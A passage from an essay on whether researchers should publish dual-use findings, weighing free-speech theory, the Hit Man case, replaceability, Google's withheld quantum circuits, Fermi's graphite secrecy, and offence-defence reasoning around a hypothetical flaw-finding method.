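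The reason for this is that an author, unlike a shopkeeper, cannot turn away one reader and still serve the rest. Weaker knowledge about a crowd does not explain it, since a bookseller with 100,000 customers may be surer that one of them is a criminal than a shopkeeper is about the nervous man at his counter. But if the team can find a way to refuse only the thieves, for example by giving the program only to maintainers it has checked, it loses much of its excuse.

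### Giving people reasons and giving them means

In *A theory of freedom of expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that another person's choice relieves a speaker in some cases. He defended what he called the Millian Principle, after John Stuart Mill. Under this principle, a government may not justify restricting speech on the ground that it led to harmful acts, if it did so only by convincing people that the acts were worth doing.

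Scanlon's reason was that a listener who acts on an argument has judged it for himself, and his judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution. If a pamphlet persuades a man that robbing banks is good, he has to consider the argument and accept it before he robs one. Scanlon thought it was different for someone who gives a robber the key to the bank or the combination of the safe. The robber already wants to rob the bank and needs only a combination that works, so he doesn't have to judge whether it gives him a reason to act.

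Scanlon also imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers a simple way to make nerve gas in a kitchen. He thought the law could stop the inventor from handing out the recipe on leaflets or broadcasting it on television, as clearly as it could stop him from giving away samples of the gas.

This is a problem for anyone who defends publication by appealing to neutrality. The inventor's leaflet can explain how to do something without making a value judgement or recommending anything, while the pamphlet in praise of robbery recommends a crime on every page. Yet Scanlon's principle protects the pamphlet and not the leaflet. Purely technical content can therefore have a weaker claim to protection than advocacy, because it does not ask the reader to make up his mind. The thief's free choice does less to excuse the flaw-finding team than it would to excuse a pamphleteer who urged people to break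 into hospitals as a protest.

A single paper can supply both reasons and means. The team's proof may help an intruder who understands it write his own program, and its measurements may convince a lazy one that breaking in has become easy enough to be worth the trouble. Both could happen to the same reader. But if the paper also gave him the method, it did more than convince him, and the principle does not cover that help.

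Scanlon's principle excludes one kind of reason for restricting speech, so speech outside the principle lacks only that protection. Volokh says the theory offers little argument for protecting speech that helps people commit crimes, but also little argument for restricting it, because Scanlon allowed that other theories might protect it. Like scientific libertarianism, the principle limits what governments may do but does not settle what an author ought to do.

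In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) gave up the foundation of this argument, calling his appeal to autonomy a mistake. He had argued that any justification for restricting speech must treat listeners as responsible for their own beliefs, and he now found this "implausibly broad". It would seem to rule out laws against false advertising, for example. He still thought that a government may not restrict political speech on the ground that it will give citizens false beliefs. His reason now was that this power would threaten people's important interest in making up their own minds about politics.

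Scanlon's 2011 approach makes the difference between reasons and means less decisive, though he did not return to that difference. He asks which interests of speakers, audiences and third parties are at stake, and whether a given power of regulation threatens them, rather than looking for one idea that marks off protected speech. He counts access to information about science among the interests of audiences. So a technical paper has a claim to protection because maintainers and students want to read it, while the inventor's recipe has hardly any. The approach requires a judgement about each kind of content, as Scanlon admits when he calls it "a messier business", but it fits cases like these better than the original principle.

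### An instruction manual for murder

American courts have considered a case much like the inventor's. James Perry, whom Lawrence Horn hired, owned *Hit Man*, a 130-page book on how to become a contract killer. In March 1993 he killed Horn's ex-wife, the boy and the boy's nurse, following many of the book's instructions closely. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders.

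For the purposes of the motion, Paladin accepted that it had intended to attract and assist criminals, that it had known and intended that they would use the book to plan and commit murders, and that it had assisted Perry. It argued that the First Amendment, the guarantee of free speech in the American Constitution, protected it anyway. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the suit.

The appeal court reversed this decision in 1997. It held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit and sent the case back for trial, without finding Paladin liable. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *United States of America* reports that the Supreme Court then declined to hear Paladin's appeal.

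Luttig, writing for the court, separated abstract advocacy from instruction much as Scanlon had. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court had protected people who argue for breaking the law, unless they mean to produce an immediate crime and are likely to succeed. Luttig held that this protection does not extend to teaching the techniques of a crime. He cited earlier cases in which courts had refused to protect instructions for making illegal drugs and a computer program for recording bets. The judges in the drugs case had rejected as a "specious syllogism" the publisher's argument that the Constitution protects the written word and so must protect the sale of his instructions.

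But Luttig thought the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability where a publisher merely foresaw or knew that people could misuse what it published. Without that protection, the threat of lawsuits could discourage innocent and useful speech, especially by those who publish to large and mixed audiences. He saw no need to settle the matter, since Paladin had accepted that it intended the crimes.

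This is legally reassuring for scientists, but it does not support the idea that the criminal's choice relieves the author morally. Luttig worried about how a rule of liability would affect other people's speech. A court may have good reason to excuse all careless authors to avoid frightening careful ones, but the authors it excuses were still careless.

*Hit Man* was also far from neutral, unlike the recipe on the inventor's leaflet. Luttig observed that it encouraged readers as well as instructing them, telling them they would succeed and dismissing their scruples. He said a jury could treat this promotion of murder as evidence of Paladin's intent. Suppose Paladin had printed the same steps in the flat prose of a laboratory protocol and admitted nothing about its intentions. The families would have had a harder case to prove, even though the book would have been just as useful to Perry.

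### How a scientific paper differs from the manual

Luttig relies on the publisher's intention, the detail of the instructions and the lack of any legitimate use for them. All three distinguish *Hit Man* from an ordinary scientific paper, but some are better guides than others to whether an author should publish.

Intention is the clearest difference in court. Volokh describes the case of a man convicted under American computer-crime law after telling people about a security flaw. In 2003 the government asked for the conviction to be reversed. It argued that such a disclosure could be a crime only if he meant to help people violate security, not if he meant to press the producer to fix the problem, and it conceded that it had not proved the guilty intention. The flaw-finding team would presumably be safe on this view. Good intentions do not always prevent legal threats, though. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard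 threatened a group of researchers with legal action for publishing information about a security bug, but later withdrew the threat.

Volokh nevertheless thinks that tests of intention are not very helpful. After the lawsuit took *Hit Man* off the market, several people posted the text on the internet, apparently to protest against censorship. They did not want to help murderers, so a law against intentionally assisting crime would not apply to them, but a murderer can learn as much from their copies as from Paladin's. Knowing a publisher's intention helps a good deal in judging how much to blame him, but very little in predicting the text's effects.

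Luttig found the instructions in *Hit Man* so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" with the killer. The team's paper describes a general search, and a reader must still choose a program, run the search and work out how to exploit what it finds. Adding a worked example of a break-in would bring the paper closer to a manual. But detail is hard to use as a test because defenders need it too. A maintainer who hears only that his drug pump has a flaw somewhere cannot repair it. Volokh says that what makes such information useful to well-meaning readers is often what makes it harmful when others misuse it. The team could give the pump's maker the detail needed for a repair privately, without publishing it.

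General usefulness is the best guide of the three because it bears directly on what honest readers would lose if an author withheld something. Luttig thought a jury could find that *Hit Man* had no genuine use except to help murderers. Volokh disputes this. The book sold about 13,000 copies, and the trial judge knew of only one buyer in ten years who had used it to kill. Volokh suggests that most of the others were curious or enjoyed imagining themselves as daring mercenaries. He is probably right about the readers, but their entertainment matters little compared with three deaths. They could also have got it from a thriller, whereas a hospital engineer has no such substitute for the technical results she needs.

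Volokh combines these considerations into a test of his own, under which the law could restrict speech that substantially helps criminals in any of three situations:

- The speaker tells a few people who he knows are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has virtually no lawful use, even if he publishes it to everyone. Volokh's examples are other people's computer passwords and social security numbers.
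- The information helps people do extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

He is confident about the first and tentative about the others, which he fears could lead to wider restrictions. Steven Gey, another law professor, largely agreed with him but said that the protection would depend on how narrowly courts read the exceptions (quoted in Volokh 2005, *Does My Academic's Heart Good*).

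The flaw-finding paper would probably fall under none of the three. A student who emailed the program to a known gang would fall under the first. The team would fall under the second if it printed passwords it had found during its tests, even if they were true and value-neutral. American law on explosives makes a similar distinction between a known recipient and the public. According to Volokh, the statute prohibits spreading instructions to the public only if the speaker intends a crime, but it prohibits giving them to a particular recipient if the speaker merely knows that the recipient plans one.

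The exception for extraordinary harm should worry scientists most, because it can apply even when the publisher means well and the work has good uses. A virologist might publish the changes that let a deadly virus spread between people, wanting only to help vaccine makers, who could use the information. Her intention and the paper's usefulness would distinguish her from the publisher of *Hit Man*, but Volokh would still let the law restrict her paper. Anyone who used it to start an epidemic would have chosen freely to do so, but she would have had to count the deaths in full when deciding whether to publish.

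## Whether withholding a result changes what happens

The flaw-finding team might accept that it must take into account the break-ins that thieves choose to commit, and still see no point in withholding its method. Other groups also work on automated search, and if one of them is about to publish the same method, withholding it may protect nobody and only give a rival the credit. A result's replaceability is the likelihood that someone else would soon produce or publish it.

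People who say "someone else will publish it anyway" are making both a prediction and the moral claim that an author need not justify an act that changes nothing. Even if the prediction is correct, withholding the result may delay its publication long enough to matter, so the researchers still have a decision to make.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose break-ins do 10 units of harm a month once the method is public, and maintainers will finish their repairs at the end of month 6 whatever the team does. If the team publishes today, the break-ins last six months and do 60 units of harm. If it stays silent and a rival publishes at the end of month 2, they last four months and do 40 units. The team's silence prevents 20 units of harm, even though the rival is certain to publish a paper containing everything in the team's.

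| When the rival publishes | Cost if the team withholds | Saving compared with publishing today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 0 |
| End of month 1 | 50 | 10 |
| End of month 2 | 40 | 20 |
| End of month 4 | 20 | 40 |
| End of month 6, later or never | 0 | 60 |

Each month the rival takes to publish is worth 10 units until the repairs are complete, and nothing after that. So the team has to say when someone else will publish, not just that someone will.

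The team can usually only guess when the rival will publish. Suppose the rival has a one in four chance of publishing each month, if it hasn't already. There is then an 82 per cent chance that it will publish by the end of month 6, and the team could truthfully say that the method will very probably come out before the repairs are finished. Even so, withholding the result keeps the method private for 3.3 of the six months on average and saves about 33 units, more than half of the total. Someone who heard only the 82 per cent figure would probably guess that withholding saves much less.

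Using the rival's average publication date can also overstate the saving. If the rival is equally likely to publish at the end of month 1 or month 11, the saving is either 10 or 60, so the expected saving is 35. Calculating from the average date, month 6, gives 60, which is too high because the last five months of the longer wait add nothing to the saving.

These savings depend on the repairs staying on schedule. If repairs start only once the method is public and then take six months, and a rival publishes at the end of month 2, the team's silence only delays the same six months of break-ins. It would prevent none of them unless the team also warned maintainers privately. The figures also leave out any help that open publication gives the people doing the repairs.

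Finally, the team's conduct may change when the rival publishes. Suppose the rival would have published in month 5, but the team announces that it has a fast method and will not reveal it. The rival then drops its other projects and publishes in month 2, which reduces the saving from 50 to 20.

### Whether one scientist can slow a field down

Thomas Douglas says he isn't qualified to settle how much influence individual scientists have, but he thinks they probably have some. His evidence is the voluntary pause in research on H5N1 flu, which lasted a year although any participant could have broken it. He thinks delays of months or years could be long enough to put new rules or defences in place.

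The pause is better evidence that one group can end a delay than that one group can create it. If a single laboratory had stopped work while the others carried on, progress in the field might hardly have slowed. The flaw-finding team could therefore find out who its rivals are and ask them to wait too.

Douglas also suggests that very short delays may add up. Later discoveries build on earlier ones, so holding back one result for a few weeks could delay several others and the work that depends on them. If all of that work is open to misuse, the total effect on the risk could be large. But that condition is hard to meet, because the papers that build on the flaw-finding method might include one on repairing programs automatically, which would also be delayed.

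### Google's quantum circuits

In 2026 researchers at Google tried to publish a dangerous result while withholding the means of using it. The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, much web traffic and many messaging services. A bitcoin owner has a secret number. Her software adds a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times to get a second point, which she can make public. Ordinary computers can do this calculation quickly, but nobody knows a practical way for them to work backwards from the second point to the secret number. A large enough quantum computer could find the secret number with Shor's algorithm, and whoever ran it could forge the owner's signature and take her money.

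Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break the elliptic curve keys protecting cryptocurrencies, so the practical question is how large it would have to be. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that it could break a key in minutes with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer. They got nearly twenty times below earlier estimates by designing better quantum circuits, which are lists of the operations the computer would carry out.

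Researchers in this field had usually published their circuits. The Google team published its estimates but withheld the circuits because it thought the field had advanced far enough to make publishing such details imprudent. A private warning to defenders would not have been enough, because replacing the cryptography in a currency that nobody controls could take years, and its users need to know how urgent the work is. The team also worried that a frightening estimate without evidence could itself be an attack, by damaging confidence in cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the American government, and they urged other research teams to follow their team's example.

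To support its estimates, the team published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people verify that a statement is true without learning why. Suppose someone runs a public program that adds two secret numbers and gets 5. She can produce a short piece of data showing that the program ran correctly and returned 5. Anyone can check the data, but it doesn't reveal whether her numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

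In Google's case, the secret input was a circuit and the program was a simulator. The simulator ran the circuit on 9,024 test inputs, checked each answer, and counted the qubits and the Toffoli gates, the operations that use the most resources. The inputs came from a scrambled summary of the circuit, so the team could not simply pick easy ones. The circuit added two points on the curve, a step that Shor's algorithm repeats 28 times in this attack and that accounts for most of the resources it needs. A reader who trusted the simulator therefore learned that the team had a circuit for this step that almost always worked and was no larger than the team claimed.

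Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof that passed the same check. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes two mistakes in the simulator. It did not check that every operation in the circuit was of a valid type, and some invalid operations acted as Toffoli gates without being counted. It also let a circuit erase a qubit in a way that real quantum hardware does not allow. The company used these mistakes to forge a proof that it had a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, when the true number of gates was almost six million. Google corrected the simulator, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

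The forgery did not help attackers break keys, but it weakened the case for this way of publishing. The proof was supposed to spare readers from taking Google's word for the estimates, but until the correction they could not have told a true claim from an invented one. Trail of Bits pointed out that such proofs still require readers to trust programmers instead of quantum scientists. The company also said it found the mistakes only because Google had published the simulator's code.

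### How the secret came out

Google's circuits stayed secret for about two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) then described circuits of similar size, with about 1.5 per cent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, also released his code. He said he was following the earlier practice of making results fully reproducible, and that Google's arguments for secrecy were outside the scope of his paper.

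*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which more than a hundred people, helped by AI agents, competed to shrink a circuit for the same step. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. It began at 10.75 billion and had fallen to 1.496 billion by 26 July, just under half of the 2.993 billion for Google's circuit. The organisers warn that the two scores are not strictly comparable, partly because the contest circuit receives one of the two points as ordinary data, which makes its task easier. They also built a version closer to what the full attack needs that still used fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's circuits. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the currencies at risk, is an author of both the Google paper and the contest paper.

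Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement at Google, congratulated Schrottenloher and gave his own account in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He says he made the discovery about a year earlier and had expected to publish it as usual, until people objected. The proof was a compromise, and he did not expect the secret to last the year. He now thinks researchers should publish openly, for three reasons.

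The announcement drew attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a question by a hundred. Those people also learned from the announcement that a solution existed, so they did not have to worry about wasting their time. He mentions George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals can also use a proof of this kind to identify whom to threaten. If large quantum computers already existed, Gidney says, it would be idiotic to publish a proof that you alone knew how to carry out an attack with far fewer resources.

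These are good objections to announcing a secret, but none applies to a team that says nothing. Gidney's conclusion therefore also depends on his belief that defenders need to know what resources an attack would require. The flaw-finding team could accept all three of his reasons and still keep quiet about its general method, if it could warn maintainers without revealing that it had one.

The dates fit his first two reasons fairly well. Nobody is known to have matched the circuits in the nine or ten months that Gidney had the improvement before the public knew of it, and Schrottenloher matched them two months after the announcement. But an earlier paper could also explain the timing. About four months before the announcement, Gidney and his colleagues had published a way to multiply numbers using less space, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Their method records each choice made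 during a calculation and replays the record later, instead of keeping all the intermediate numbers. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding two points on an elliptic curve, and Schrottenloher read the paper and applied the idea to elliptic curves. Contestants then took it from him, according to Long and colleagues' companion paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026).

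Because the team had already published the key idea, this case doesn't show how long a better-kept secret would have lasted. It does show that, to protect the circuits, the team would also have had to withhold a paper on another subject that most readers would have thought harmless. Gidney compares secrets to lies, since keeping one means keeping others. The same is probably true of the flaw-finding method if its proof relies on a general theorem about search that the team presented at a conference last year.

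Two months of secrecy also achieved almost nothing in this case, regardless of what ended it. In the earlier calculation, each month was worth 10 units because thieves could use the method at once, but nobody could have run the quantum circuits in April or May 2026. Secrecy would have helped only if it had lasted until somebody built a large enough machine. Gidney puts the probability of this happening within years at between 10 and 50 per cent, and Google aims to finish replacing its own vulnerable cryptography in 2029. Short delays help most when attackers can act now and defenders will soon be ready.

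### A graphite measurement in 1940

Withholding a result may have had a much larger effect during the Second World War. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at Columbia University in New York measured how readily carbon absorbs slow neutrons. The kind of nuclear reactor they wanted needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and their figure suggested that very pure graphite, which is cheap and plentiful, would work. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed Fermi to keep the figure secret from Germany. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed.

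In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured graphite himself and concluded in early 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mostly from one factory in Norway, and it never built a working reactor. Many accounts of the bomb therefore treat Fermi's decision to withhold his graphite result as one of the most valuable such decisions in the history of science.

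*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) reconstructs the errors in Bothe's measurement of graphite in Heidelberg. Absorption is measured in millibarns, and a higher figure means that a nucleus is more likely to capture a neutron. The figure for Bothe's graphite works out at 7.7, whereas the Manhattan Project used 4.9. The air gaps in the apparatus, which Werner Heisenberg later blamed, were too small to matter. Bothe's most avoidable mistake was to copy from Heisenberg a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. He also dismissed the possibility that traces of boron were absorbing neutrons, though the chemistry that hid the boron from him was not understood until the 1950s. If he had used the scattering value he adopted in 1944, and had known what another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found about impurities, he could have arrived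 at 5.0.

If Fermi's figure had been published, Bothe would probably have looked for a mistake in his own measurement. Historians disagree about whether this would have changed the German project. Mark Walker has argued that the army officials in charge knew about Hanle's work and understood that pure enough graphite would work, but thought it too expensive to make when they could get heavy water from Norway. If he is right, they would have learned little new from the published measurement. Even if he is wrong, a correct figure for graphite would not have relieved the project's shortages of money, materials and people.

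The case still exposes a weakness in the argument from replaceability. Any good physicist with graphite and a neutron source could attempt Fermi's measurement, and Bothe did so within a year, but he got the wrong answer. A rival may fail or make a mistake, and then the original author's silence does more than postpone the result. The team cannot count on this, but it should not assume that every rival will succeed.

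Bothe also knew less than Schrottenloher about what others had found. The Columbia group had not announced that it had an encouraging figure, so Bothe had no reason to doubt his own discouraging one. Schrottenloher knew before he began that small circuits existed and how small they were.

### How quickly others catch up in AI

AI companies face the same question when they decide whether to release a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. A company that keeps its model closed runs it on its own servers, where it can refuse customers' dangerous requests. If open-weight developers will soon match a closed model, keeping it closed only delays unrestricted access to its capabilities.

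Several organisations have estimated that delay. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, measured by an index that combines many tests. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. The gap is larger in cyber capabilities, the skills that would matter to the flaw-finding team's thieves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had half a year before. FutureSearch mentions an American government evaluation that put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind.

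One way to measure such a gap is to choose a test score and count the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months. It also explains that this method may overstate the gap if evaluators run more closed models than open ones. The first model to reach a score has often had some luck on that test, and running more closed models gives them more chances at a lucky score.

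In the earlier calculation, a four-month gap would prevent 40 of the 60 units of harm, and a gap of six months or more would prevent all 60. So a company that kept a dangerous model closed could do a lot of good if defenders were ready to use the time. But these figures describe the best closed models as a group. They do not show how much delay one company causes by withholding its model while a competitor sells a similar closed one, or whether an open model with the same overall score has the particular capability that worries people.

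### When withholding changes nothing

If a rival will publish the complete and correct flaw-finding method this afternoon, the team would prevent no harm by withholding it. The team has to decide whether that is enough to excuse publishing this morning.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this sort of excuse in a 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). The essay begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job if he refused. A hired killer or a police torturer could offer the same excuse, and few people would accept it. Yet Glover finds the argument very hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

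Glover first separates acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one. A hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, which is one lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

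Research on quantum attacks is rather like the second raid. According to Schrottenloher, researchers estimated in 2021 that breaking another common kind of encryption would take 20 million qubits, and a more recent paper by Gidney lowered the estimate to one million. Many small improvements contribute to such reductions. If a hundred of them together brought a successful attack forward by a year, each would have brought it forward by three to four days on average, so its author could not claim that it made no difference.

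The principle does not apply to an exact duplicate. Once the rival's paper is out, thieves have the method, and they learn nothing new from a second copy. Glover compares such cases to an election, where one more vote for a candidate who wins by a thousand does not change the result.

People often respond to such excuses by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this rarely helps. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that the answer depends on how the act is described. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if every scientist did so only when an equally able person was certain to take her place if she refused, the result would be the same as if they had all refused.

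Glover thinks the side effects of refusing are more likely to make a difference. Someone who turns down the weapons job can do useful research instead, whereas the person who takes it might never have done any. A refusal on principle may influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Wiener's open letter probably did more good through such side effects than by keeping his paper from one engineer. But Glover admits that side effects will not always settle the matter. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have little influence and a great deal to lose.

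Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Disclosure customs could work the same way, since each team that withholds details makes it easier for the next team to do so. Google tried to start a spiral of restraint by appealing to other researchers. It had little success, because Schrottenloher kept to the older custom and Gidney then recommended returning to it.

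The belief that someone else will publish can also be self-fulfilling. For example, three teams might have the flaw-finding method, and each might be willing to wait six months if it expected the other two to wait. If each expects the others to publish, all three publish today, and the harm is 60 instead of zero. Each team would be right that its own silence would have changed nothing, but together they could have prevented the harm by agreeing to wait.

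### Taking part in a collective wrong

Thomas Douglas's third doubt about the argument applies even if a scientist cannot affect the outcome. She may still have a reason not to join a group whose members together wrongfully make misuse possible. Douglas compares this to climate change, where one person's choices hardly affect the temperature, but many people think that person still has a reason to limit their emissions.

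The comparison fits the small improvements in quantum attacks better than it fits a duplicate paper, since every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the warming. But the case of the three teams shows why something like Douglas's idea must be right. If people were responsible only for harm that would not have happened without them, none of the teams would be responsible for any of the break-ins, even though together they made every break-in possible.

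Glover is wary of this kind of reason. He calls it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this, but he thinks admiring someone's character is different from agreeing with her decision, and that other people may suffer because she refuses to take part. Suppose the rival's paper will contain only the method, while the team's also tells maintainers how to close the most common flaws. If the team holds back to avoid taking part, the hospitals will face the same thieves without that advice.

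Publishing while others wait may also be unfair. Glover thinks it unfair to stop helping to push a car uphill, because the others then have to push harder. He sees no unfairness in staying at home when one's party will win an election anyway, since nobody else finds it harder to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, replies that people who care about fairness think it matters even when nobody carries an extra burden. The dispute hardly affects publication, because a team that breaks a shared agreement to wait does burden the teams that kept it, which lose the credit for their work.

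Douglas claims only that a scientist in such a group may have to assess how people will use her results. This is reasonable even when a rival is about to publish, because she might learn that the rival would agree to wait. If she finds that nothing can stop the method from coming out today, she still has a reason not to publish it herself, but even a small benefit to the hospitals would outweigh it.

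## Whether openness protects better than secrecy

Secrecy keeps the flaw-finding method from maintainers as well as thieves, so it doesn't reduce the harm if repairs start only when the method becomes public. Suppose repairs take six months from the day maintainers learn of the method, and a rival will publish it at the end of month 2. Break-ins still do 10 units of harm a month from the day thieves get the method until repairs are complete.

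| What the team does | When thieves get the method | When repairs are complete | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes today | Today | End of month 6 | 60 |
| Stays silent | End of month 2 | End of month 8 | 60 |
| Warns maintainers privately today | End of month 2 | End of month 6 | 40 |

A private warning ahead of publication, called coordinated disclosure, saves 20 units by giving maintainers a two-month start.

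Publishing could still be better than a private warning if it brought in enough help. If programmers around the world read the paper and cut the repair time from six months to three, publishing today would cause only 30 units of harm. Publishing is better than the private warning whenever it brings the repair time below four months. Much of the dispute about openness is therefore about how much outsiders can help with defence.

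### The case for openness

The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that outsiders contribute a lot to the security of software but little to that of armies. Shevlane and Dafoe summarise his reasons in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and news of a flaw prompts programmers to change the code. An army that published the location of its land mines would help the enemy and learn almost nothing from other readers.

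Some AI researchers have made a similar case for releasing tools that people could misuse. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, an AI model that writes fake news articles, and published the code, then released the full model some months later. The team argued that propagandists could easily build such a model, and that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it. A model that writes fake articles can also help detect them.

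Openness also lets outsiders check a claim, as Trail of Bits did with Google's quantum circuits. This can protect defenders from wasted effort. If the flaw-finding team's method mostly reported flaws that didn't exist, hundreds of maintainers might spend six months rewriting harmless code.

### The case for secrecy

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a classification of "information hazards", risks that arise from the spread of true information. The honesty and care that make a result impartial also make it more useful to someone who wants to do harm. For example, a thief trying to steal patient records is more likely to succeed with a sound method than with a false one.

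Secrecy protects people best when the attackers could not have produced the information themselves. In its plan for preventing biological attacks that use AI, the American research organisation RAND (2026) says that cutting off materials and information may stop a person who works alone with few resources. A state or a well-funded group is harder to stop, and RAND thinks it may be more effective to make an attack take more resources or to raise the chance of getting caught. RAND does not think any single safeguard is enough, so its plan has nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and others include screening customers, watching for signs of misuse and responding quickly to outbreaks.

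An author can also try to warn of a danger without publishing the means to cause it. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* describes a team that used an AI tool to look for molecules with the properties of nerve agents. In under six hours, the tool produced 40,000 candidates, some of them predicted to be more toxic than any known agent. The team reported this but withheld the chemical structures. Regulators and would-be poisoners both learned of the danger, but the poisoners would still have had to find the structures themselves. Gidney's objection that announcing a secret encourages others to look for it applies here too.

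### Whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe weigh these two cases using the offence-defence balance, an idea from international relations that compares how easy it is to attack and to defend. They ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge would help attackers or defenders more. Their framework lists factors without weighting them, so anyone who uses it has to estimate each factor and then judge their combined effect.

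Publishing a result does less damage if attackers would have learned it anyway. They might discover it themselves, and if they readily share what they know, one attacker's discovery may be enough to inform the others.

They might also read it in another group's paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore this possibility when deciding whether to publish. In their view, authors should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than what difference their own paper makes. Otherwise, three teams could all publish because each expects the others to.

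Asking only what would happen if every team did the same is risky for a team with a real rival. If every team kept the flaw-finding method secret, thieves would not get it from a paper, and silence would seem harmless. But the rival will publish in month 2, and silence will then lead to 60 units of harm because nobody has warned the maintainers. The question about the whole field is useful to a journal or professional society writing a rule. The team needs to ask it too, but it can't ignore the rival.

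### Whether attackers could use it

Attackers must also be able to understand a paper and act on it. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without expensive equipment or years of training. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

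Suppose five intelligence agencies could invent the flaw-finding method themselves, 200 criminal gangs could build a working program from the paper, and 20,000 amateurs could only run a program someone else had written. Publishing the paper gives the method to the gangs, and publishing the program too gives it to the amateurs. Neither gives the agencies anything they couldn't have worked out.

This partly supports publishing the proof and withholding the program. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper without code often leads others to write the code. Withholding it also makes defense harder for people with few technical skills, such as a volunteer who maintains a small clinic's booking system.

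### Whether defenders can turn it into a repair

A paper helps defenders only if it tells them something they didn't know. If a technology has a single obvious misuse, a warning about it adds nothing. Warnings are much more useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which of them an attacker will find.

Defenders also need a remedy, which may not exist. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of research on enriching uranium. Publishing it in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities but no better able to protect their own, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a bunker. Research on how to make a virus may be similar if nobody can develop a vaccine. The flaw-finding method is different because a maintainer can use the list of flaws to make repairs, even though a thief can use it to break in.

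For openness to protect people, the remedy has to reach everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, and much other software updates itself over the internet, but locks have to be changed by hand. In 2003 a computer security researcher, Matt Blaze, showed that someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the master key that opens them all. The only complete remedy he knew of was to give up master keys, which building owners find useful. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the custom of his own field, where researchers usually warn the maker and then publish.

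Shevlane and Dafoe think there is a reasonable case for the custom of publishing software flaws once the maker has had time to repair them. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks and distribute it quickly, and keeping a flaw secret gains little because attackers may well find it themselves.

The flaw-finding method fits this pattern less well than a single flaw does. Repairing a flaw removes it for good, but the method will find others, including flaws that programmers introduce next year. Maintainers will therefore need to keep using the method themselves rather than rely on a list of flaws sent to them once. Some of the programs also run on drug pumps, which, like the locks, a technician has to update one at a time.

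The framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe say that these benefits could justify publishing a result even when it helps attackers more than defenders.

### Why AI may be harder to repair than software

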